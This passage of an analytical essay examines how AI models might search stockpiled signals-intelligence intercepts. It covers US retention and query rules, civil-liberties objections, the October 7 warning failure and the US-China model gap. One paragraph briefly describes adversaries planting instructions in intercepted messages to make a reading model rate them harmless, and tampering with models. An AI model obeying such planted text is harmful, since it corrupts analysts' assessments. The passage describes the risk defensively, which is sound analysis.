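Because a certification lasts a year, the NSA can keep an unreviewed message for between five and six years. With the invented ten-year half-life for information about spy networks, a six-year-old message still has 66 per cent of its original value when the NSA deletes it. Six years of stored messages are worth about as much as five years of fresh collection on such networks, whereas 20 years of them would be worth nearly 11.

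Under the exception for encrypted messages, the five-year limit starts when the message is decrypted. If the NSA intercepted an encrypted email in 2015 and decrypts it in 2030, it may keep the text until 2035. Under a rule like this, the Venona telegrams could have stayed in the files for all 37 years of the project. An American agency can therefore build up encrypted traffic for decades while it deletes unread traffic that was never encrypted.

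The words "secret meaning" could become important once models read everything. If a model flags two people's calls because they keep talking about a wedding that never takes place, the NSA could argue that they may be using a code and that it can therefore keep the calls beyond the usual limit. A model that suspected codes too readily would let the agency keep many messages under an exception intended for a few.

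Executive Order 12333 has similar limits. The Defense Department's rules, which cover the NSA, let the agency keep unevaluated information about Americans for up to five years, though officials can extend this period too. Older foreign material may survive longer, but nobody outside the agencies knows how much does.

### Who may search it, and for whom

An analyst who searches Section 702 data for an American must enter a name, email address or other identifier, and the agency records it. The search must be likely to produce foreign intelligence or, for the FBI within narrow limits, evidence of a crime. Since 2024 the law has also set out how FBI staff must get approval. In 2025 the FBI used 7,413 search terms for Americans, and the NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center together used 7,724.

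When the NSA writes a report, it normally replaces an American's name with a label such as "US Person 1", a practice called masking. An official who needs the name to understand the report can ask for it, and the NSA records its decision. It revealed 24,487 identities in response to such requests in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report on foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure.

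The NSA's procedures also define "processing", which includes transcribing a call, labeling its language or sorting it into a folder. Showing the call to a person goes beyond processing, and so does using its content for intelligence analysis, even if no one sees it. This distinction was workable when a program transcribed calls and an analyst then searched the transcripts. It is harder to apply to an AI agent, which may transcribe a thousand calls, form a theory about them and choose its next search in one run.

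### The civil-liberties case

These rules relied partly on the limits of human labour. An agency could hold millions of Americans' messages, but its staff had time to read few of them and had to name the person they were looking for. Just Security argues that language models remove those limits without changing the wording of the rules.

Its objection to the query rules is the most serious. A model that searches by meaning can find an American without anyone typing that person's name. An analyst might ask who in the United States is helping a foreign company avoid sanctions, and the model might read everybody's messages to produce five names, but the record would show only one question about a company. The model can also write its own follow-up searches without a person approving each one.

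AI also weakens retention limits by making exceptions easier to justify. Officials can keep a message beyond the five-year limit if they decide that it has intelligence value. Writing that justification used to take someone's time, but a model can write millions of them. If it produced reasons for keeping ten million messages, an official who spent a minute on each would need more than 80 working years to check them. Analysts may also mark more messages as potentially useful, because a later model might find a connection they can't see. The five-year limit would then apply to far fewer messages.

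The article's claim that officials could keep the messages indefinitely is slightly overstated. If the government extends how long it keeps a category of Section 702 messages about Americans, it must set an end date and report the extension to the court. But messages that meet the standard for inclusion in an intelligence report have no such end date, and under Executive Order 12333 the government has no court to report to.

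Masking hides a name but leaves the facts around it. Suppose a report describes "US Person 1" as the owner of a crane company in Savannah who met a Turkish delegation in May. A model with access to the web might name the owner in seconds. Someone could then learn the identity without requesting it, and there might be no record that they had. How often this would work depends on the details in the report. In the public tests on interviews about AI at work, models found evidence of identity for only 3 or 4 per cent of the speakers, but an agency's model could also search the agency's own files.

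Just Security adds that AI could choose far more foreign targets, which would bring in more Americans' messages. The public might not notice, because the NSA doesn't publish how many of those messages it collects. The article also questions whether anyone can test a model that predicts who is dangerous, because if a person it flags never attacks anyone, the model may have been wrong or something else may have stopped him. Analysts may trust the model anyway because its output sounds confident. A system that retrieves and cites documents is easier to check, but the government has not disclosed whether agencies use such systems on intercepts.

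Past violations support these concerns. The FBI has searched databases containing Section 702 messages for information about Americans millions of times. The surveillance court called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread", and they included searches for people arrested at protests and checks on political donors. The article warns that a government could use a model to profile its opponents' beliefs and contacts from data it already holds. It says Congress should make agencies disclose how their models perform and show that the rules on keeping, masking and searching data still work when a model reads it.

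### The agencies' reply

Defenders of Section 702 answer that people check compliance at every stage. Justice Department lawyers review the reasons for each selector. If they ultimately find one improper, the NSA must destroy what it collected and recall or revise its reports. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports the federal privacy board's finding that the FBI followed the newest query rules 98.5 per cent of the time. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and the board worried that staff had become reluctant to make even proper ones.

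The defenders also say such a search needs no warrant. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that the government may read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI can look at tax returns without a warrant when it investigates tax fraud. The surveillance court has agreed four times. Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* reports that in February 2025 a federal district court became the first to hold otherwise, and that its decision is under appeal. If the appeals court upholds the decision, the agencies would have to decide whether a model's reading of an American's messages is also a search.

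The compliance figures cover only what an agency counts as a query, a weakness that matters especially for AI. The FBI had a tool with a drop-down menu for narrowing results to particular people, and it did not count using the menu as a query. The Justice Department shut the tool down in 2024. The Brennan Center, citing press reports, says that the FBI went on using a similar tool and that the NSA and CIA have their own. Nobody audited those searches, so part of the fall in the FBI's numbers may come from searches that were not counted.

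The judge who approved the March 2026 certification objected to these tools, according to a New York Times report quoted by The American Prospect (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) also reports the objection, citing an anonymous source. The opinion is still secret. The privacy group EPIC has sued to obtain it, and Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law by withholding it. POGO's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules* describes a 2021 watchdog report that found continuing violations in the NSA's searches for Americans.

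If officials and a judge can disagree about whether choosing a name from a menu is a query, they will surely disagree about a model that reads 10,000 messages to answer one question. The agencies' reply is therefore convincing for searches that people type but weak for those that models carry out. Software could help because an agency can record every message a model opens, though it can't record what an analyst remembers. But these records protect Americans only if the rules treat them as searches and someone outside the agency examines them.

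The warrant dispute is about searches for Americans, so it does not affect the main use of stored intercepts, which is searching for foreign targets. Even under a warrant rule, an analyst could look for a Russian general's old calls without a warrant.

### Rules on training a model

In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman agrees that the rules suit databases better than AI, but complains that they hold the agencies back. He discusses guidance that the intelligence office issued in November 2024. Under that guidance, an agency that buys a finished model has not "collected" the company's training data, as long as the agency can't access it. If the agency trains the model further on information covered by its own rules, such as messages about Americans, it must apply those rules to the result.

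Feldman gives the example of an agency that trains a model on a million messages, one of which later reaches its deletion date. The agency can delete the message from a database, but it can't reliably remove the message's influence from the model without retraining it from scratch. Rules on sharing could mean that everybody who uses the model needs permission to see all million messages. The guidance also suggests that each question put to such a model may count as a search of the data behind it. Feldman expects cautious lawyers to conclude that their agency shouldn't train models on this material at all.

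Unit 8200 trained a model on 100 billion words of intercepted Arabic. The best public systems get half the words wrong in Moroccan Arabic, but an American agency that wanted to train its own model on intercepted recordings of the dialect would first have to deal with any Americans' speech in them.

Feldman's conclusion is a prediction about lawyers, and the guidance gives them some discretion. It requires compliance with the relevant rules "where applicable", and the NSA's Section 702 procedures exempt work necessary to create or test its systems. It is unclear whether that exemption covers training a language model. Feldman also thinks agencies can reduce the risk of a model repeating private messages if they add noise during training, filter its answers and test it for leaks, though he concedes that none of these methods is perfect.

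Agencies can also connect an unchanged model to a database. The model searches for relevant messages and reads them to answer, but the messages stay in the database, where the agency can still delete them on time. Feldman considers this slower and sometimes less capable than using a specially trained model. It is still enough for most triage and linking of stockpiled messages, so the guidance has more effect on how well models understand difficult material than on whether agencies can use them.

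### Britain's rules

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 explicitly permits bulk interception of overseas communications. A minister must issue each warrant and a judicial commissioner must approve it. Warrants last six months unless renewed, and analysts may examine the material only for the purposes they list. To pick out the messages of someone in Britain, analysts generally need a further warrant. American campaigners want a similar requirement for Americans' messages.

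Protection depends on where a person is, so a French student in Leeds has more protection than a British pensioner in Spain. An agency must destroy material once it has no lawful reason to keep it. The Act sets no five-year limit, but official guidance has put the normal maximum for unanalysed intercepts at two years. In 2024 Parliament made it easier for the agencies to hold large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, partly so that they could train AI models. British law is stricter than American law on approval for bulk collection, and may leave a smaller backlog to search.

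### Classified networks and separate compartments

An agency that uses a model on intercepts must run it on a classified network with no internet connection, so the supplier has to deliver the model's parameters or install them in a secure data centre. Security staff then test the software, and the supplier needs cleared engineers to maintain it. Each new version goes through the same process. If approval took nine months and the supplier released a better model every three, analysts would always be three versions behind.

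Computing power is a smaller problem. If one AI chip can read 5,000 tokens a second, a thousand chips could read the 2.4 trillion tokens estimated for Israel's archive in less than a week. Agents that follow leads need more computing power because they read the same messages repeatedly. If 2,000 analysts each ran 50 searches a day and every search read two million tokens, the agency would need about 460 chips running day and night, plus some to write the answers. A large agency can buy that many, though building a secure site for them takes time.

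Compartments are harder to deal with. Agencies divide their secrets so that one spy or careless employee can't expose everything, and they often hide how they obtained a message even from other analysts. But fusion works best when a model has access to all the records at once. Suppose an agency has ten compartments of equal size and an analyst has access to three. That covers 30 per cent of the records but only three of the 45 possible pairs of compartments, so a model with the same access would miss 93 per cent of the links between compartments.

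Giving one model access to everything would fix this but create a worse danger. Edward Snowden had to find and copy documents, but a person with his access and such a model could ask it for the names of every source in Moscow. An agency could instead let an automated system compare records across compartments and report only that a match exists. A few people with full access would then decide who else may see the match. Relying on so few people would limit how many links the agency could use.

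The NSA announced a reorganisation in September 2026. A new structure can bring AI specialists closer to analysts, but it doesn't change who may see which records unless the agency also rewrites its access rules.

### Dependence on AI companies

In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency has a leading role in a voluntary government programme for testing models, though Kosiba didn't name the companies involved. He presented the approach as consistent with a White House directive on adopting AI (Bennet, 2026, *Tim Kosiba*).

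According to VandeHei, the NSA already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delays them, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This gives the agency an early view of what the next models can do. Permission to test a model for dangers does not cover running it on intercepts, which requires a contract, a copy on the NSA's own network and the company's agreement on how the agency may use the model.

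An agency can lose access to a model even when the supplier is American. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model amid a dispute between the company and the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). The dispute began earlier that year, when Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and declared the company a supply-chain risk.

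A ban on "mass domestic surveillance" might not have stopped agencies from using the models on stored intercepts. Just Security points out that the government does not apply that phrase to Section 702 or Executive Order 12333, because neither is aimed at Americans. A company that wanted to keep its model from reading Americans' intercepted messages would have to name those programmes in the contract. It would also have trouble checking that the agency complied, because it can't see what happens on a classified network.

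An agency can usually recover from losing one supplier, as Unit 8200 may have done after Microsoft withdrew. The NSA can turn to OpenAI, Google or an open-weight model on its own machines, but it would have to repeat the security approval and rewrite its tools, and the replacement might be worse for some tasks. Feldman warns that the 2024 guidance makes agencies more dependent on suppliers, because it pushes them towards commercial models that they can't inspect or adapt.

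### Which limits delay use and which prevent it

The judgements in this table apply to the United States and assume that the agencies follow their rules.

| Limit | Effect on the use of stored intercepts |
|---|---|
| Deletion of unreviewed messages | Prevents it permanently |
| Expiry of the last Section 702 certification in March 2027, if Congress does nothing | Prevents much new collection, but leaves stored messages |
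| Query and masking rules | Restrict searches for Americans, with little effect on foreign targets |
| Guidance on training models | Delays specially adapted models and may prevent some |
| Compartments | Prevent some links until leaders change the access rules |
| Approval and installation on classified networks | Delay it by months for each model |
| Computing power | Delays it until the agency builds a site |
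| Loss of a supplier | Delays it while the agency changes models |

A government in a hurry could remove most of these obstacles by changing a rule or signing a contract, which fits the head-start view. But in the meantime, the NSA deletes its oldest unread Section 702 messages as each certification passes the five-year mark. If getting a suitable model onto its network takes a year, about a sixth of that backlog will be gone before the model can read it.

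## Does faster processing lead to better warning and decisions?

Even if an agency is allowed to search its stored intercepts and has a good model, someone still has to believe what the model finds and act on it in time. Governments have often had good evidence of a surprise attack before it happened. Faster processing helps most when warnings arrive late or sit in separate files, and much less when leaders have already decided what the evidence means.

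### Signals, noise and what leaders expect

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), asked why Japan's attack of December 1941 surprised the United States even though American codebreakers were reading Japan's most important diplomatic cipher. She used "signal" for evidence that points to a particular danger and "noise" for the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. American officials had plenty of signals, but they were scattered among several agencies. Bureaucracy delayed some reports, and secrecy kept others from people who needed them. Much of the other evidence pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia.

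Faster processing would have delivered some of the signals in time. On 6 December, the Japanese consulate in Honolulu told Tokyo that there was still a good opportunity for a surprise attack. The US Army translated the message on 8 December, the day after the attack. A current model would have translated it in seconds. But officials would also have received many more messages about South-East Asia, and those were not false, since Japan attacked there too. The book's foreword attributes the failure to "a poverty of expectations", meaning that officials prepare for the dangers they know, and extra translations don't change that.

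In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought the major ones came mainly from leaders' psychology, because leaders often dismiss correct estimates. He also thought that most proposed reforms either take too much of leaders' time or cause new problems. Before the October 1973 war, for example, Israeli officials disregarded signs of attack that contradicted their analysts' finished reports. In the Cyprus crisis a year later, American officials made the opposite mistake and paid too much attention to the latest raw reports. A rule that prevents one of these mistakes makes the other more likely.

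If processing took no effort, the leaders Betts describes would have more to read but no more time to read it. He recalled that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he could never read all the analysis relevant to his work. False alarms would also take time to check and could damage the credibility of people who believed them. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, had expected an attack in May 1973, and when none came, he lost the standing to argue with intelligence officers that October.

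In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, Wirtz (2024) draws from Betts's work the paradox that intelligence failures are inevitable even though accurate signals always exist before a major one. If so, investigators will nearly always find a warning in the files afterwards, but that does not show that a search beforehand would have picked it out.

A standard formula shows when extra reports change a reasonable person's mind:

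odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio

A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report would be if an attack were coming than if it were not. Suppose an official thinks there is one chance in 1,000 of an attack, and each report has a ratio of 3. Seven independent reports raise the chance to 69 per cent. But if the official believes the enemy would hold the same military drills whether or not it planned to attack, each report of a drill has a ratio of 1, and a thousand of them leave the chance at one in 1,000. Faster processing supplies more reports, but the official still decides what ratio to give each one.

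### What Israel knew before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters from Gaza broke into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel's military intelligence already had a copy of the plan. According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, it found an early version in 2018 and a more detailed one, which it named "Jericho Wall", in May 2022. The later version was 40 pages long and described drones disabling the border cameras before fighters attacked villages and bases. The attack followed it almost exactly, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation.

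There were also signs that Hamas was rehearsing. In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 reported that several battalions of Hamas's elite force were training twice a week, apparently to seize Israeli villages. She wrote that this was "preparation for the real thing". Border sentries, most of them young women, reported people studying the fence with maps and practising on a model of an Israeli tank.

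Senior officers discounted these reports because they believed that Hamas could not carry out a large invasion and didn't want one. They thought Hamas valued the money from Qatar and from Gazans' jobs in Israel. One senior officer called the warning "completely imaginary", and a commander threatened a sentry with a court martial if she kept talking "nonsense". In September, the Gaza Division's own analysis described weekly drills by six Hamas battalions, but its intelligence officer still concluded that Hamas would keep the peace, which in the formula means giving the drills a likelihood ratio close to 1.

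About six hours before the attack, Israeli intelligence learned that several dozen Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. The chief of staff and other commanders discussed this in the early morning. Hamas had activated such cards in earlier exercises, so the commanders decided this was probably another exercise and left the border forces as they were.

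Hanan Gefen, a former commander of Unit 8200, told Lappin in *'There was no focal point on Oct. 7'* that Shin Bet (the domestic security service), the sentries and other units had been sending reports separately, and that nobody put them together. He said the officers would have reached a much clearer conclusion with a full day, but they had about three hours. In 2025, a military review panel found no "information vacuum" and concluded that proper analysis of that night's intelligence could have led to a clear warning, according to i24NEWS's *IDF review panel*.

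The table separates the parts of the failure. The right-hand column is a judgement, since no one has rerun the evidence through a model.

| What went wrong | What better processing could have changed |
|---|---|
| Nobody combined the reports from the last night and the days before | A good deal, because software could have put them in one place within minutes |
| Some senior officers who read the 2022 plan did not know that its core dated from 2018 | A good deal, because a search could have linked the two versions |
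| Superiors dismissed junior staff's warnings | Something, if commanders had let a system send such warnings higher |
| Unit 8200 had stopped intercepting Hamas's walkie-talkies | Nothing afterwards, though cheap transcription might have kept the interception going |
| Leaders believed that Hamas was deterred | Very little |

Knowing that the two versions of the plan were linked might have mattered. Sources told Ynetnews that senior commanders might have asked for more troops on the border if they had known Hamas had been developing the plan for five or six years. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, said he had not heard of the plan at all until late October 2023. An ordinary search tool could have brought it to his attention earlier if someone had thought to use one.

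Unit 8200 stopped monitoring the walkie-talkies because it considered this a waste of effort, and in 2021 it stopped covering Gaza at night and at weekends. Attackers used walkie-talkies to coordinate the assault. A unit that could transcribe radio traffic with little effort would have had less reason to cut back, so easier processing can increase what an agency collects as well as what it reads.

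#### When a weak warning is enough

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a study that revisits Pearl Harbor, models the choice between warning a leader now and waiting for more evidence. A simple version of the model applies to the SIM cards. If an alert costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth ordering when the chance of an attack exceeds *C*/*L*. If the loss would be 1,000 times the cost of the alert, any chance above 0.1 per cent is enough.

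The commander of one of the first battalions to respond said that a single hour's warning would have let him prepare his troops and close the roads. So a limited alert could have been worthwhile even if an exercise was a much more likely explanation. Better processing might have raised the commanders' estimate of the risk, but they could also have acted on the estimate they had. But an army that orders an alert on every doubtful night will run into Elazar's problem, because its soldiers will stop taking alerts seriously.

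#### Technology in place of expertise

Roni Numa, the retired general in charge of the military's review of Jericho Wall, thinks technology made matters worse. He said he was shocked to find people in the units who believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic experts, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). Someone who knows the language and culture can interpret a remark, while a transcript only records it. Numa's criticism is serious, but he was speaking at a museum event and gave no example of a call that software had caused anyone to misread.

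The public record is still incomplete. Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reported that Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry three years after the attack. Numa's committee may investigate only military officials, not the political leaders whose beliefs Hanauer and Connell consider a main cause.

### Complaints from inside the NSA

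Leaders' beliefs may have been the main problem in Israel, but some NSA staff thought their own agency's problem began earlier, with too much data. The Intercept's *NSA Officials Privately Criticize "Collect It All" Surveillance* (2015) describes about a dozen internal documents from the Snowden collection. In January 2012, one analyst told a story about two people who buy melons for a dollar each and sell them for the same price. When they notice they are making no profit, one suggests getting a bigger truck. The analyst had been trying to find out which collection of phone metadata mattered most and had found no measurements to go by.

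*The SIGINT Philosopher* (2011), a column on the NSA's internal network, asked whether there is a limit to how much thousands of clever people can take in together. The columnist doubted that computers would help, because past automation had often given staff more to keep up with. Techdirt's *Snowden Docs Show GCHQ, MI5 To Be All Haystack, No Needle* cites a leaked report on MI5, Britain's domestic security service, which warned that the agency could collect significantly more than it could fully use and that this risked "intelligence failure".

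According to a GCHQ slideshow, an analyst with three leads, one of them interesting, may have time to follow that one up, whereas 300 leads with ten interesting ones are "probably not much use". At half an hour each, 300 leads take 150 hours to check, or about four weeks. Today a model might cut the list to 30 and keep nine of the ten interesting leads, and the analyst could check those 30 in two days. That would solve much of the problem GCHQ described, provided the model was that accurate, but the earlier arithmetic on false alarms shows how hard that is when important messages are very rare.

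These documents are selective evidence. Mid-level staff wrote most of them, some said the agency was coping well, and The Intercept was openly critical of mass surveillance. They also predate language models. But two of the writers cited the economist Herbert Simon's argument that information uses up its recipients' attention, which still applies. Models can reduce what analysts have to read, but they do not give a president more time.

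### Can models challenge the prevailing view?

Those who expect AI to improve warning have a good reply to Betts, which is that a model can do work that people skip because it is tedious or unpopular. Israeli intelligence could have given a model the Jericho Wall plan and asked it every week which steps Hamas had rehearsed, which were missing, and which new reports did not fit the theory that the drills were for show. The model could have reread all the sentries' reports each time and shown that the activity at the fence had grown from once or twice a week to every day.

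A commander also can't threaten a model with a court martial. That matters because fear may outlast the reforms. Gordon and Rubinstein (2026) wrote in *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* that Israeli personnel were still afraid to raise warnings. But commanders decide what questions to ask a model, and they can ignore it as easily as they ignored the sentries.

Human challengers did not help Israel either. In the weeks before the attack, the army set up "red teams" to question its assumptions about Hamas, but at the end of September they largely agreed that Hamas's leader was acting pragmatically and did not want escalation. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph told Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that many people in Military Intelligence had warned of war in 1973 and its chief had ignored them. By 2023, in contrast, most of the directorate shared the mistaken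 view of Hamas. A model whose information about Hamas came mainly from the directorate's own reports might well have produced the same error, and a second model would add little if both relied on the same files.

Experiments with forecasters are more encouraging. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), 991 people answered six questions about future events. Those who could consult a GPT-4 assistant were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than those with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. The researchers made one of the assistants overconfident and told it to neglect base rates, yet it helped about as much as the one they told to follow good forecasting practice. People may therefore have benefited from arguing with the assistant or from the extra information.

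The participants had no careers at stake and no superiors to persuade, so the study tested only individual judgement, which is half of the problem Betts describes. No agency has published a similar trial with analysts and real intercepts. Some evidence suggests that formal methods for comparing explanations broaden analysts' thinking. Hanauer and Connell cite a RAND Corporation study which found that American intelligence reports using these methods covered a wider range of possible outcomes, though this does not mean that the reports' predictions were more accurate.

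Bajak reported that Rhombus Power, the contractor on the fentanyl project, says it used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance with 80 per cent certainty. One correct forecast is weak evidence unless we can also see the company's other forecasts. A firm that made ten such predictions at 80 per cent should expect about two to be wrong, and nobody outside Rhombus can check how often its predictions were wrong. The sources were also all public, so the case is little evidence of what a model can find in intercepts.

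### How errors reach a decision

A model that processes more intercepts can also spread more mistakes. Mulchandani, the CIA's former technology chief, compared generative models to a "crazy, drunk friend" who can be insightful but also makes things up. Suppose a model summarises 400 calls and adds a date for a weapons delivery that nobody mentioned. An analyst puts the date in a report. Months later, another model cites that report as support for the date, so the invented date now appears to have two sources.

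A real fact can also seem better supported than it is. If two reports come from one intercept with a likelihood ratio of 3, a reader who treats them as independent will multiply 3 by 3 and get 9. An agency can prevent this only if it can trace every summary back to the original recording. According to The Cipher Brief, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said that analysts are still experimenting with how to validate and cite AI-assisted findings.

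Just Security argues that agencies must also know a model's training data, biases and typical failures, which companies often want to keep secret. Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the CIA, told Bajak that no president would accept the explanation that "the black box just told me so". But some presidents may accept it, because a fluent answer with a probability attached can look better supported than an analyst's hesitant one, and people in a hurry are less likely to ask where it came from.

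An adversary can exploit this. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, compared analysis to doing a jigsaw puzzle while someone steals pieces and adds others from a different puzzle. Ynetnews reported, in an account of the investigations into the 7 October attack, that the Israeli military has acknowledged that Hamas deceived it at several levels. In July 2022, the general who would command the southern front on 7 October concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only through deception.

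This kind of deception can work on a model without any false message. If Hamas activates Israeli SIM cards in several exercises and nothing follows, a system that learns from the past will treat the next activation as an exercise. People who suspect that a model reads their messages could also plant instructions in them, such as telling it to rate the conversation as harmless. Such instructions, like mass-produced fake calls, are a danger mainly in newer intercepts. An adversary might also tamper with the model itself, which Bajak reported in 2024 was a White House concern.

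### The school in Minab

The most serious recent case in which officials have blamed over-reliance on AI is a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. It happened after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help select targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

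*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

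The evidence therefore does not show that a model chose the school or misread anything. If the officials are right that the intelligence was outdated, the error could have been in the records before any software used them, and an accurate summary of an old file would have repeated it. This is a particular danger with stored intelligence, because a database may present a ten-year-old record of a building's use in the same way as yesterday's, although the older record is much less likely to be true.

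People could check a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, by dividing the work. If confirming a building's current use took half an hour, the checks would take 500 hours, or about 21 people on duty around the clock. The Cipher Brief puts the total for the 38-day air campaign at roughly 13,000 targets. If even half of one per cent of those had rested on outdated records, 65 targets would have been wrong. Software could make the check easier by showing the date of the newest evidence for each target and blocking any target whose evidence was too old.

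### Waiting for approval

Such checks take time, and according to the essay in The Cipher Brief, coordination and validation now limit how fast intelligence can move. Faster analysis can add to the delay. Suppose a review desk can approve 40 reports a day and receives 35. By the standard formula for a single queue with random arrivals, the average report spends 1/(40 − 35) of a day there, or about five hours. If AI helps analysts write 39 a day, the average rises to a full day. At 45 a day the desk never catches up, and after a month 150 reports are waiting, so part of the agency's backlog has moved from unread intercepts to unapproved reports.

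The essay calls on leaders to redesign the whole process so that an ambassador could question an AI system and get a validated assessment in the half-hour before a meeting. Most of the difficulty is in the validation. A system can answer in seconds from reports that people have already checked, but nobody has checked a new finding from the stockpile. On the night before the Hamas attack there were only three hours, so a slower and more careful procedure would have been useless.

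Most findings from old intercepts are less urgent. If a model finds evidence in a six-year-old call that an official may have been taking bribes, another week of checking would do almost no harm, while a false accusation could ruin an innocent person or expose the source. An agency could therefore keep its slow checks for the backlog and use a faster procedure for live warnings, as the Berlin Tunnel's operators did. The two calls that the NSA intercepted on 10 September 2001 needed the faster procedure, but a person or a model would still have had to recognise that before anyone had read them.

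## How quickly could rivals close the gap?

Most findings from a stockpile can wait a week while somebody checks them, but whether they can wait a year depends on how soon rivals can do the same work. To match the leader, a rival needs models, stored data, computing power and an organisation that can use them. China's models are roughly half a year behind American ones on public evidence, and the country has enough computing power to read whatever data it has stored. But it cannot go back and record the calls that the leader recorded, and outsiders know very little about how well its agencies are organised for this work.

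### How far Chinese models trail

Testers usually take a new Chinese model, find the older American model with similar scores, and count the months between the two releases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* provides running estimates, based partly on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, including those in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the British government's figures for hacking skills. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares nine public tests with eight private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on. The leading open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese, so estimates for them apply to China too.

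| What the testers compared | Source | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023, general ability | Epoch AI | 7 on average (from 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight models since January 2026, general ability | Epoch AI | 4 on average |
| DeepSeek V4, general ability | CAISI | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2, general ability | CAISI | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2, hacking | CAISI | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | UK AISI | 4 to 7 |
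| GLM-5.3, hacking | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |
| Open-weight models, public tests | *How far behind are open models* | 4 to 6 |
| Open-weight models, private tests | *How far behind are open models* | 8 to 10 |

The private tests are probably the better guide to unfamiliar work such as intelligence analysis, so the longer estimates deserve more weight.

Other measures make the gap look much smaller. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports Stanford University's figure of a 2.7 per cent difference between the two countries' best models. This is consistent with a lag of several months, because scores bunch together once a test becomes too easy. GLM-5.2 got 98.6 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5 on one set of school competition mathematics, but CAISI gave them 42 and 80 on an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in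 another programming language.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the best American models on long tasks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps needed to take over a simulated company network. The best American models averaged 28.5.

All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. If the leader gains a point a month and the follower is eight points behind, the leader was at the follower's level eight months ago. But if the follower gains only half a point a month, it will take 16 months to reach the leader's present level. The estimates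 also leave out models that American companies have not released, some of which the NSA examines.

The lag may be about to grow. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, which could now slip into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. If a company's new models are five months behind at release, its average lag is eight months with a release every six months and 11 months with a release every year, because it falls further behind between releases. The reports about Z.ai and Moonshot come from unnamed insiders, and Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same week.

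### Whether reading intercepts needs the best model

Transcription and translation often don't require the best general-purpose model. Alibaba's model tied with Google's in the public test of translating speech into Chinese. Two of the five best set-ups for identifying people from artificial interviews used open-weight models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models.

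For these tasks, the important date is when a model first becomes good enough. If the first adequate model for a language came out in March 2025, a country eight months behind had one by that November. At the end of 2026, both countries have had an adequate model for more than a year, and the leader's newer models may only reduce an error rate that was already tolerable.

Language may even favour China. The best service in the automated-bank test was far more accurate in English than in Mandarin, so at least with that service, Chinese analysts would get better transcripts of American calls than American analysts would get of Mandarin ones. American analysts may also need to transcribe Gan, which public systems do badly.

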